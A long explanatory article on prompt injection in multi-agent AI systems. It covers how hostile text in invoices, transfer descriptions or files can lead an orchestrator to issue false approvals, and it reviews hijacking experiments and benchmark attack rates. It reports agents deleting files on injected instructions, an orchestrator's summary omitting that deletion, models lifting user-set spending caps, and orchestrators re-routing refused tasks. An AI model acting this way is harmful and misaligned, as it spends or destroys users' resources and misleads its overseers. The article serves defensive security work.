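# Prompt injection and authorization bypass when one AI agent directs another

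## How one agent's instruction can stand in for a human approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Companies often run several agents together. One agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts and instructs the others, some of which can pay invoices, issue refunds, trade or change records. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. When such text reaches an orchestrator, the orchestrator may order a subordinate agent to make a payment that a person should have reviewed first. The subordinate may make the payment because the order came from the same source as all its legitimate orders.

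### Agents, tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes how an agent turns that text into action. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and fills in the details. Ordinary software passes the call to the system that carries it out, such as a database or a payment service. The result then joins the model's context (all the text the model is working from), and the model proposes another step. Each step depends on everything in the context, including documents and messages that outsiders wrote, so the sequence isn't fixed in advance.

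Most tool calls that matter also need a credential, a key or token that the receiving service accepts as proof of who is calling. A tool and a credential together give an agent transaction privilege, the technical ability to move money or change important records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which decides whether a given action is allowed. A credential tends to blur the two. With the simplest kind, a fixed key, holding the key is enough to get a request accepted, and the service cannot tell an agent doing its job from the same agent acting on an attacker's text.

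Orchestrators delegate by writing instructions, and a subordinate usually sees little else. According to Kilo's *Orchestrator Mode*, a subtask in the coding tool Kilo Code does not inherit the context of the task that created it. The parent task passes information down in the initial instructions and receives a final summary back. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can give each subagent its own instructions, tool restrictions and permission settings, so subordinates can also differ in what they are allowed to do. This separation keeps each agent on a narrow job, but it also means that a subordinate may never see the conversation in which a person approved an action or didn't.

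### Direct and indirect injection

An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing hostile text into the system, or indirectly, by placing the text in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. Indirect injection doesn't require the attacker to interact with the system.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes tests that the security firm Blue41 ran for Bunq, a European digital bank. Anyone who sends a transfer can write its description. When a customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the description entered the model's context with the rest of the data, and a transfer of two euro cents was enough to make the assistant deliver a phishing message. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the assistant did not move any money. But an orchestrator that reads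 incoming invoices takes in text from strangers in the same way.

The weakness lies in how models handle text from different sources. As Surapani and colleagues put it, an agent has permission to read an invoice but not to take orders from it. Yet the invoice and the firm's instructions sit in the same context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sets out the order of precedence that typical deployments intend: developer, operator (the business running the agent), user, and then environment, which covers everything the agent reads as it works. Chu argues that most implementations nonetheless treat text from the environment as highly trusted.

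Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to respect the order reduces how often the models propose unauthorized actions, but they do not think training is enough on its own. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable when a model is writing a paragraph of text, but not when it is making an irreversible payment, because an attacker can keep trying.

### The $40,000 invoice

Suppose a firm requires its finance director to approve any payment above $10,000. This rule is a review gate, a point at which an action must wait for a person's approval. An orchestrator agent reads invoices and decides what should happen to them, and a payment agent makes the payments. The payment agent's credential allows payments of up to $50,000 because the agent also pays the large invoices that the director approves.

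In version A, the rule exists only in the orchestrator's written instructions, which require it to get the director's approval before passing on anything above $10,000. An invoice for $40,000 arrives containing hostile text that causes the orchestrator to skip the director and instruct the payment agent to pay, with a note that the invoice is approved.

The payment agent has no approval record to check, so it cannot verify the claim that a human approved the payment. The instruction comes from the right sender, in the usual form, for an amount below the credential's limit. Even a payment agent that resisted every injection attempt would pay, because it received an ordinary instruction containing a false statement rather than hostile text. The payment service then correctly authenticates the credential, and the payment goes through.

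Surapani and colleagues trace almost the same route in a constructed example. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes that request to a finance subagent without telling it that the task was read-only. The subagent's tool presents a valid credential, and the service that receives the call can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that an outsider's text triggered the call. Security researchers class this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate powers on behalf of a party that lacks them.

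The payment agent's compliance was expected behavior, not a defect in that agent. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a Claude orchestrator acts as operator or user for its Claude subagents, and they are meant to act on what it sends. Anthropic's engineers encountered the consequence while building automated permission checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent, so delegated tasks "look fully authorized". The engineers added a check at the moment of delegation, when software can still recognize that the orchestrator chose the task and the user did not request it. The check can refuse the hand-off, but it relies on a language model's judgement, so it makes a bad delegation less likely without ruling it out.

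Version B moves the rule into the payment service, which refuses any payment above $10,000 unless it finds an approval record for that payee and amount. Only the director can create this record, through a system that neither agent can write to. When the same invoice arrives, the same hostile text redirects the orchestrator, and the payment agent receives the same message and makes the same call. The service finds no approval record and declines the payment. Tying the record to the payee and amount prevents a genuine approval for one invoice from covering another.

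The injection succeeded equally well in both versions, which differed only in where the rule was located. Muruaga states that an approval gate written as a prompt instruction is not equivalent to one in a policy enforcement point, which is software outside the model that can block a call. Muruaga's design requires a valid approval token for high-impact actions and treats natural-language instructions, whoever wrote them, as data that can never authorize anything. Like Version B, the design assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the approval service or forge its signatures.

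Papers disagree about whether the orchestrator could perform such a check. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a separate control layer for agents, argues that orchestration systems cannot guarantee authorization however well they are built, because they arrange plans and do not intervene when an individual tool call executes. That conclusion follows from how the paper defines an orchestrator. Surapani and colleagues include a guard in the orchestrator's runtime among the possible enforcement points, and say it would have more information about the workflow than a check at the payment service. The two positions are closer than they look, because a runtime guard is conventional software wrapped around the orchestrating model, and neither paper would count the model's own statement that an action is authorized as enforcement.

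Version B also has limits. A fraudulent invoice for $9,000 goes through in either version, and the director may approve a false invoice in good faith. The rule also works only if the agents can't change it. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes a test by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers in which nine out of ten leading models got around the rules their users had set and lifted the caps on spending. If an agent can raise its own cap, version B protects the firm no better than version A.

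### Three directions of influence

In the invoice case, the harmful message travels from the orchestrator to a subordinate. Hostile influence can also travel from a subordinate to its orchestrator, or between agents with different owners.

Under Anthropic's constitution, an orchestrator should treat what its subagents return as information to weigh, not as instructions from someone with authority over it. So between an orchestrator and its subagent, only the orchestrator's messages carry authority, at least on paper.

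*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) documents a run in which a user wanted Python advice from a local web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second, assigned to verify the first one's work, confirmed the page's contents and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both responses and gave the user a confident summary that left out the deletion. In this single illustrative run, the orchestrator failed by accepting tainted work; it did not order the deletion.

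A compromised agent can manipulate the orchestrator above it, which then spreads the compromise to the whole system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) calls this cascading injection and distinguishes it from direct injection through the user's interface and injection through messages between agents. Injection through these messages is particularly hard to defend against because they move through internal channels that a filter at the system's outer edge never inspects.

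When two agents have different owners, the receiving agent does not have to obey the sender. If Claude negotiates for one person against an agent representing another, Anthropic's constitution does not require it to follow the other agent's instructions. But the receiving agent may have few ways to verify anything. Surapani and colleagues sketch a workflow between two organizations that share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store, and where each side can verify only its immediate counterpart. They based the sketch on protocol specifications and found no documented implementation in the literature they reviewed. The loss in which the trading agent Bankrbot acted on text from the chatbot Grok also involved agents with different owners.

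*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pattern in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks an agent that has it to perform the action, and the second agent accepts the request as properly authorized. This can occur in any direction between agents. In version A, the orchestrator is the agent without permission and the payment agent is the one with it. The same framework describes a variant in which the agent without permission launches a new agent to perform the action, which can happen only in systems that let agents create other agents.

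Much of the published evidence concerns agents influencing their peers or the agents above them. In Surapani and colleagues' classification of injection attacks, the multi-agent class begins with a compromised subagent, as does the enterprise example Chu uses to introduce the danger. Findings about this kind of influence transfer poorly to the question of whether a payment agent will act on a false approval from an agent above it. An orchestrator is meant to weigh the reports it receives, so accepting a bad one is a failure, whereas a payment agent that carries out a bad order has done roughly what its designers intended. A low rate of orchestrators accepting bad reports would therefore be weak evidence about how often payment agents carry out bad orders.

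### Bypassed, switched off or never there

Reports of unauthorized payments by agents often don't distinguish between three cases: a review gate was in place but failed to stop the payment, a gate was available but someone had turned it off, or the firm never had one. The ledger looks the same in all three, showing, for example, a $40,000 payment with no approval on file, but only the first case is evidence of how well review gates work.

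Version A barely meets the first condition, because its gate was just a sentence in a prompt. If the firm had given the payment agent a $50,000 credential and never required anyone's approval, the same invoice would have caused the same loss. That would not have been an authorization bypass, because the firm would have authorized the agent to pay, even if doing so was unwise.

Claude Code shows how the middle condition comes about. According to Anthropic's engineering article, it asks the user before running commands or modifying files, but a setting disables all of these prompts. The setting is tempting because users accept 93% of the prompts anyway, and Anthropic acknowledges that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

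In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that an automated check would replace action-by-action approval by default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. An October update extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team.

By default, these sessions do not wait for a person to approve actions; an automated check reviews them instead. This does not necessarily make the sessions less safe, since Anthropic reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its own testing. However, the earlier engineering article warned against treating the check as a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A harmful payment in such a session would count as a failure of the automated check, not as evidence that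 an attacker had got past a human reviewer.

The first condition also has a difficult case. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show one agent's general intention but hide the payment call another agent will make, and actions that execute automatically if nobody answers the approval request in time. These threats come largely from AI-assisted modelling, so they are possibilities rather than recorded incidents. In the hidden-payment case, a person does click "approve" but doesn't know what the click releases. If that click also created a valid record for the payee and the amount, the payment service in version B would pay.

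## What access-control theory says about borrowed authority

Every payment an agent makes relies on somebody's authority, which becomes a problem when the payment service cannot determine whose. This problem arose in computer security decades before language models. The standard account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page note about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

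### Hardy's compiler

Hardy calls the story nearly true and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare and stored them in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files there.

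The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had a licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system's check was correct, because the compiler was making the request and had permission to write there. But the compiler had authority both from the customer who ran it and from Tymshare's licence, which was meant for the statistics. When the compiler requested to open a file, it had no way to state which authority it was relying on.

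Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Making the compiler refuse to write to any file in its own directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there, while protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". A firm that adds a line to an agent's prompt after each bad payment is also building up a complicated set of rules, and the agent will enforce them less reliably than Tymshare's system did.

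### Ambient authority and capabilities

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting any particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

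Hardy's alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and permits its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and Tymshare would give it another for the statistics file. A customer who knew only the name of the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

In version A of the invoice example, where the approval rule exists only in the orchestrator's prompt, the payment agent has ambient authority. Its credential works for any payment up to $50,000. The firm gives the agent permission to pay, but the payee and amount arrive as text that may come from a stranger's invoice. The agent combines that permission with that text every time it pays. Miller and colleagues warn that when the name of a resource and the authority over it are passed separately, recombining them is likely to create a confused deputy.

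With capabilities, the payment agent would have no general power to pay large invoices. The director's approval would create a capability for one payment of a specific amount to a specific payee, and the orchestrator would pass it along with the instruction. Hostile text could still get the orchestrator to write "approved", but that word is not a capability, so the payment would fail. The approval record in version B has much the same effect.

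Capabilities can also narrow as agents pass them on. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes turning the user's authorization into an initial grant that limits the purpose, the operations, the destinations and the number of further hand-offs. Each agent can narrow the grant before passing it on but cannot expand it. If a user asked an orchestrator only to summarize invoices, the orchestrator could not authorize a finance agent to pay one.

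Capabilities don't make an agent impossible to confuse. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several capabilities can still go wrong if it tries each one until one works. A payment agent with ten approved payments waiting might make one of them at the wrong time, although the money would still go to a payee the director had approved. *DelegateGuard* also proves a limit on how well capabilities can protect secrets. If an agent may send information to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends cannot prevent a leak. Permission to email an outside accountant, for example, does not determine what the agent puts in the email.

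Common agent software falls well short of this design. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment services. By default, all three restrict which tools a model can use, but none requires a check on whether a particular call is allowed, given its amount or payee. The paper calls the restriction on tools "capability gating", a confusing name because a capability in Hardy's sense would carry the specific permission that these defaults leave out. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and the audit did not cover Stripe's own servers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that delegate to each other. It found that three of four popular frameworks ship no confinement and the fourth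 offers only part of it.

### Why checking the sender is not enough

A firm might respond by making the orchestrator prove its identity. Chu lists authentication between agents and message signing among the defenses for multi-agent systems, where agents tend to trust a message based on the sender's role or rank. A signature stops an outsider from impersonating the orchestrator or altering its messages in transit. It doesn't help in version A, where the real orchestrator sent the false approval, because a signature doesn't prove that a message is true.

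More elaborate credentials leave the same gap. As Surapani and colleagues explain, one kind of token requires the sender to prove it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is harder to reuse. Another identifies the software that is running, and a third identifies the person who logged in. None of them shows that the model chose this payment for a purpose the person authorized. The gap widens as agents summarize the task for one another, and the final call can be properly authenticated yet have little connection to the original request.

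People also mistake authentication for authorization. A clerk who pays an invoice because the request came from a manager's real email account has confirmed which account sent the request, but not that the payment was authorized. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the pattern is not specific to AI, but considers language models particularly susceptible because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

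Authentication does help when a tool uses it to decide about a specific action. The security firm Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant whose tool fetched the records of any patient the model named. A stricter prompt blocked a direct request for another patient's records, but instructions hidden in a file got past it. The fix was to have the tool take the patient's identity from the login session, so the model could no longer choose the patient. Payments are harder because a login doesn't identify which supplier the firm should pay. That information has to come from another source, such as an approval record. Mellafe Zuvic adds that it must never come from a model's output, even indirectly.

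### One channel for instructions and data

Hardy's compiler at least ran fixed code. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model is a worse deputy. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database executes input, such as text from a web form, as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. But a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

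The article recommends limiting what a confused model can do, for example by reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's invoice would then have no more power to pay it than the stranger has.

The single-channel argument shows that failure is possible, but not how common it is, and training can make it less common. David C accepts this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. In Mellafe Zuvic's summary of a test of 27 models, flagship models attempted unauthorized calls at an average rate of 0.189, compared with 0.603 for cheaper models of the kind firms might use for high-volume work. The comparison doesn't isolate training as the cause, but it shows that models with the same weakness can fail at very different rates.

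An attack's success also depends on the action it requests. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that five of 20 attack scenarios never succeeded. All five required destructive or high-privilege actions, such as deleting files, and the paper suggests that safety training suppresses these more reliably than it suppresses sending data to an attacker. Payments may not get the same protection, because paying an invoice is routine for a payment agent, while deleting a database is an unusual request for most agents.

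Surapani and colleagues object to relying on training alone, partly because nobody can verify a trained model against every possible input and because a model's refusal leaves no audit evidence of a policy decision. A lower failure rate is still useful despite these objections, but how useful depends on what other safeguards prevent hostile text from causing a payment.

### The chain as a product of probabilities

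For an attack to go from an invoice to a completed payment, four things must happen. The hostile text manipulates the orchestrator (M), the orchestrator issues the harmful instruction (I), the subordinate complies (C), and no gate stops the payment (N). The probability of a loss is

P(loss) = P(M) × P(I | M) × P(C | M and I) × P(N | M, I and C)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first applies only to attacks that have already got that far.

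With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the first three probabilities, the product is 0.27, so about one attempt in four causes a loss if there is no gate. A gate that blocks 95% of the payments that reach it cuts the probability of a loss to 0.0135.

An attacker who can retry has a better chance of succeeding than the rate for a single attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 0.0135 and K at 100, it is about 74%. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results when they vary.

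| Invented case | Chance of loss per attempt | Chance of at least one loss in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.27 | Almost 100% |
| Gate stops 95% | 0.0135 | 74% |
| Gate stops 95%, and manipulation succeeds half as often | 0.00675 | 49% |
| Gate stops 99% | 0.0027 | 24% |

A percentage is a suitable measure for a gate that makes occasional mistakes, such as a tired reviewer or a model that screens payments. The rule in version B gives the same answer every time an attacker repeats an attempt, so a blocked attacker gains more by finding what the rule doesn't cover than by trying again.

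### Why independence is doubtful

Attempts on the same system are rarely independent. Suppose that 1.35% of hostile texts always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1.35%, but an attacker who sends one randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 1.35% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 different texts brings the chance back to about 74%. For an attacker who repeats one text, the formula applied to the average rate gives an upper limit, and any variation in success rate between texts puts the true chance below it.

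*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The researchers sampled responses from Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts, using 49 different settings for how the model picks its words. The average success rate for a single response stayed around 0.2, except at the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average success rate for one attempt therefore doesn't determine the success rate over many attempts.

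Published results for prompt injection also depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that model, which Anthropic has since replaced. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

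Real attackers and defenders also react to earlier attempts. David C expects attackers to refine their attempts, which would make later ones more likely to work. But failed tool calls can alert a defender, who may stop the attack long before the hundredth attempt.

### Why rates from different studies do not multiply

The later probabilities in the formula are conditional, so we can't combine a manipulation rate from one paper with a compliance rate from another and a detection rate from a third. A reviewer who catches 95% of bad payments in general may catch a much smaller share of those that come from invoices convincing enough to have fooled an orchestrator.

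Studies also count different things. Mellafe Zuvic counted attempted calls in a sandbox that blocked any real effect. A single model both read the hostile text and made the call, so each rate covers steps that the chain divides between two agents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first method had 392 responses to find a success and the second had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Grading errors can also distort a comparison. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, but a grader that is 80% accurate on both reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

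Attack success rates vary by setting, even for a single model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. A low rate can also mean that the agent never encountered the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* found that over the first three positions tested, each extra turn before the hostile text appeared cut the odds of success by roughly two-thirds, largely because more tasks had finished by then.

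Access-control theory cannot predict how often an attack will be tried or will succeed. Hardy's analysis would be the same whether one customer in ten thousand thought of naming the billing file or every customer did. The theory also cannot show how often an orchestrator passes on a false approval, or how often a payment agent acts on one. An experiment that runs the whole chain, from hostile invoice to attempted payment, measures directly how often both happen, but only for the agents, attacks and gates it includes.

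## Experiments in which hostile content redirects the orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted hostile content in web pages and local files, gave multi-agent systems tasks that involved reading it, and recorded whether the systems ran the attacker's code. When the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, web-based attacks succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Against some combinations of model and orchestrator, attacks succeeded every time.

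The experiment also covered Google's Gemini 1.5 models. All of these models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date. The attack route depends less on the particular models, because it relies on how agents share work.

### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues treat a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents. An edge joins two agents if one can pass work or messages to the other, and each run of the system traces a path through the graph. The system's control flow is the order in which agents act and the job each one receives, much as control flow in ordinary software is the order in which a program's instructions execute.

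Control-flow hijacking means using content the system reads to change the path through the system, so that it reaches an agent or function the user's task did not call for. In version A of the invoice example, the path should run from the orchestrator to the finance director and only then to the payment agent, but the hostile invoice removes the finance director from it.

The researchers attacked systems built with AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three toolkits for making agents work together. A typical attack begins with a harmless request that requires one agent to read a file or web page. The file or page contains hostile content written to look like a status report on the task. The agent passes on what it read, as it is supposed to. The orchestrator treats this as a real progress update, revises its plan, and sends the attacker's code to an agent that can run it.

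The reading agent never has to obey the attacker, so the attack is hard to prevent by telling orchestrators how much authority to give each message. An orchestrator that treats reports as information rather than orders, as it should under Anthropic's constitution, still changes its plans in response to them, so a false report can change those plans even if it carries no authority.

### When every agent looks safe on its own

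For comparison, the researchers tried direct requests for the harmful action and ordinary indirect injection, in which the hostile text openly gives instructions. The hijacking attacks succeeded even when the individual agents were not susceptible to either. A firm could therefore test its orchestrator and payment agent separately, get good results for both, and still have a system that fails when they work together.

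Triedman and colleagues describe cases in which one agent refused to do something harmful and the system did it anyway. The orchestrator still has the goal after a refusal, so it can give the task to another agent or rephrase the request.

Repeating a request can also make a payment more likely, even if only one agent holds the credential. Suppose a hypothetical payment agent refuses half of all suspicious requests and decides each one independently. An orchestrator that asks three times would get at least one payment 87.5% of the time. The compliance rate for a single message can therefore understate the rate for a whole run.

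### How firm the figures are

The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times, so one success more or less changes a variant's measured success rate by ten percentage points. Even ten successes out of ten don't show that a variant always works, since one with a true success rate of 74% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

Some of the paper's published averages do not match its individual results. The paper gives a headline range of 45 to 64%, but the individual results for web attacks on AutoGen average about 67, 70 and 77% in three configurations. The table of averages lists those figures under local files, so two of its columns seem to be swapped. The table also gives MetaGPT's average as 45%, although the individual results average 48.5%.

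The abstract of the version for COLM, a 2025 conference on language models, gives the 58 to 90% quoted above instead of the headline range. That figure covers web attacks on one model, so it doesn't settle what the averages should be. By either set of figures, the attacks worked about half the time or more.

The attacks succeeded at running code. That can be worse than a bad payment, because code on a user's machine may be able to steal the credentials for many payments. But an agent whose job is to execute code may accept almost any program, while a payment agent might at least balk at an unfamiliar payee, so the success rate for one is little evidence of the rate for the other.

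### Attacking the planner or the executor

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that reach the orchestrator, which it calls the planner, with attacks that reach the subordinate, which it calls the executor. PEAR is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them.

The planner can inspect the simulated environment but is instructed not to use any other tool. It writes a plan, and the executor, which has the working tools, carries out the steps and reports back. The planner can then inspect the environment again and revise the plan. The invoice example divides the work in much the same way.

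PEAR has 84 legitimate user tasks in four settings: banking, workplace chat, travel, and calendar and email management. Most come from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for single agents, with revisions. Each setting also has ten attack tasks for each of three goals:

- **Harmful actions**, such as setting up a recurring payment to the attacker or deleting a user's calendar events. The attack succeeds if the action takes place.
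- **Privacy leaks**, such as revealing a bank customer's personal details. The attack succeeds if the specific information appears in the system's output or actions.
- **Exhaustion**, such as starting a huge number of small transactions. The attack succeeds if the system times out or exceeds its limit on retries.

The researchers then inserted attacks while the systems worked on legitimate tasks. They paired each user task with the ten harmful actions and ten privacy leaks for its setting, making 1,680 combinations. They ran each experiment three times. They left out exhaustion because an injection adds retries and delay by itself, which would have distorted the count.

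The hostile text entered at one of five points. The table gives the success rates for harmful actions with two pairs of models. One pair was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the other used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles.

| Where the hostile text entered | Agent that read it | GPT pair | Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | Planner | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
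| Executor's report to the planner | Planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's standing instructions | Planner | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's standing instructions | Executor | 70.9% | 85.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that corrupting the planner does more damage than corrupting an executor, because the planner's errors shape every later step, while an executor's errors usually spoil only its own part. The GPT results support this. Attacks succeeded 21 percentage points more often when placed in the planner's initial input than in the message to the executor, and 13.5 points more often when placed in the planner's standing instructions than in the executor's.

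The evidence is weaker for the Gemini pair. Success rates differed by about three points between attacks through the planner's input and attacks through the message to the executor, and by 0.02 points between the two agents' standing instructions. Gemini's executor may have followed harmful instructions so readily that controlling the planner added little. For privacy leaks, however, attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time through the planner's standing instructions and 63.2% through the executor's.

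The paper counts hostile text in the executor's report as an attack on the executor, which is debatable because the planner reads the report. Of the five injection points, this one most resembles Triedman and colleagues' attack, in which hostile text reaches the orchestrator in a report from an agent it directs. Attacks through the executor's report had success rates of 76.1% and 77.9%. For the Gemini pair, this was the least effective of the five points, so attacks that reached the planner did not always succeed more often than those that reached the executor.

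### Orders in the planner's own words

The GPT results also provide evidence on whether a subordinate treats an order differently when the orchestrator has written it. The planner had no tools to act with, so an attack on its input normally had to pass through the executor to cause harm. These attacks caused harm in 82.0% of runs, so the executor must have complied in at least that share. When the researchers instead added hostile text to an otherwise legitimate message from the planner, the executor carried out the harmful action in only 60.6% of runs.

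This fits version A of the invoice example, where the payment agent receives only an ordinary instruction. But the comparison is imperfect because a planner that revises its plan can order the harmful step more than once, which gives the attack extra chances to succeed. The Gemini results differ in the same direction, but only slightly.

Dong and colleagues also tested attacks in which the user directly asked for the harmful outcome. Across six pairs of models, harmful actions succeeded 81 to 93% of the time, privacy leaks 69 to 80.5%, and exhaustion 73 to 100%. For the two pairs in the table, the rates for harmful actions were 85.0% and 83.5%, so text injected into the planner's input worked about as well as a request from the user.

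This may be partly because many of these actions are harmful only when an attacker requests them. A real customer may well want a recurring payment, and an employee may want to clear a calendar, so a system that refused such requests would be useless. High success rates in PEAR therefore partly measure how readily the systems carry out requests from anyone who appears to be the user, and training a model to recognize harmful requests would not necessarily lower those rates much.

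### How far PEAR's results carry

PEAR assumes an attacker with considerable access. Adding text to messages between agents requires access to those messages, and changing an agent's standing instructions requires the ability to edit its configuration. An outsider who can only send a firm an invoice, for example, can do neither. The researchers also wrote linking text by hand to make each kind of injection fit its surroundings, with separate versions for the GPT and Gemini models. The rates measure how much damage follows once an attacker is inside the system, not how often an outsider gets in.

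The paper also reports that systems which do better at legitimate tasks are easier to attack, perhaps because they follow all instructions better. The evidence for this is thin. In the paper's example, one pair of GPT models completed about 72% of legitimate tasks and had an attack success rate of 82.5%, while another pair completed about 70% and had a rate of 81%. The 1.5-point difference in attack rates is smaller than the margin of error on the 82.5% figure.

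In a separate test with more rounds of planning, the most open to harmful requests of the three GPT pairs was the worst at legitimate tasks. The lower rate for flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's test also suggests the opposite.

A finding about memory may matter more for authorization. Dong and colleagues varied which agents had a memory of a task's earlier steps. Giving the planner a memory improved performance substantially, but for most planner-executor pairs, giving the executor one as well made little difference. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 69.5% of tasks with no memory, 86.6% when only the planner had one, and 85.2% when both did.

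A firm that designs for performance often has little reason to show the payment agent what happened earlier, including whether the director ever replied, although some Gemini pairs performed better when the executor also had a memory. The attack experiments gave both agents a memory, so they don't show whether an executor without one is easier to deceive.

### Payments without a reviewer

PEAR resembles the invoice case more than Triedman and colleagues' experiment does because its banking tasks involve simulated money. But its published attack rates combine all four settings, and banking accounts for only 140 of the 840 combinations that test harmful actions.

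If every combination counts equally, the GPT pair could reach its 82.0% with no successful attacks in the banking setting, because the other three settings make up 83% of the total. The Gemini pair's 88.6% would require at least 32% of the banking attacks to succeed. If PEAR instead weights each setting equally, the minimum is 28% for the GPT pair and 54% for the Gemini pair. The real banking rates could be far higher than these minimums, but they can't be determined from the combined figures.

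Dong and colleagues also describe no review gate, so the probability that no gate stops the payment is 1 in the formula for the chain. PEAR can show how often a system without a gate takes a harmful action, but not how much a gate would help or how often an attack would bypass it.

To measure the whole invoice case, a benchmark would need hostile content from an outsider, a subordinate that can pay, and an approval step that an attack could bypass. It would also need to record separately how often the orchestrator gave the bad order, how often the subordinate attempted the payment, and how often the payment went through. Triedman and colleagues' experiment includes the outsider's content, and PEAR includes the subordinate that can pay. The tests by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers that PYMNTS reported included a spending cap, which limits amounts but doesn't require anyone's approval.

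### What developers report for current models

Newer models resist injection much better than these results might suggest, at least when developers test them one at a time. Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August 2026 update in which indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for a later model, which implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

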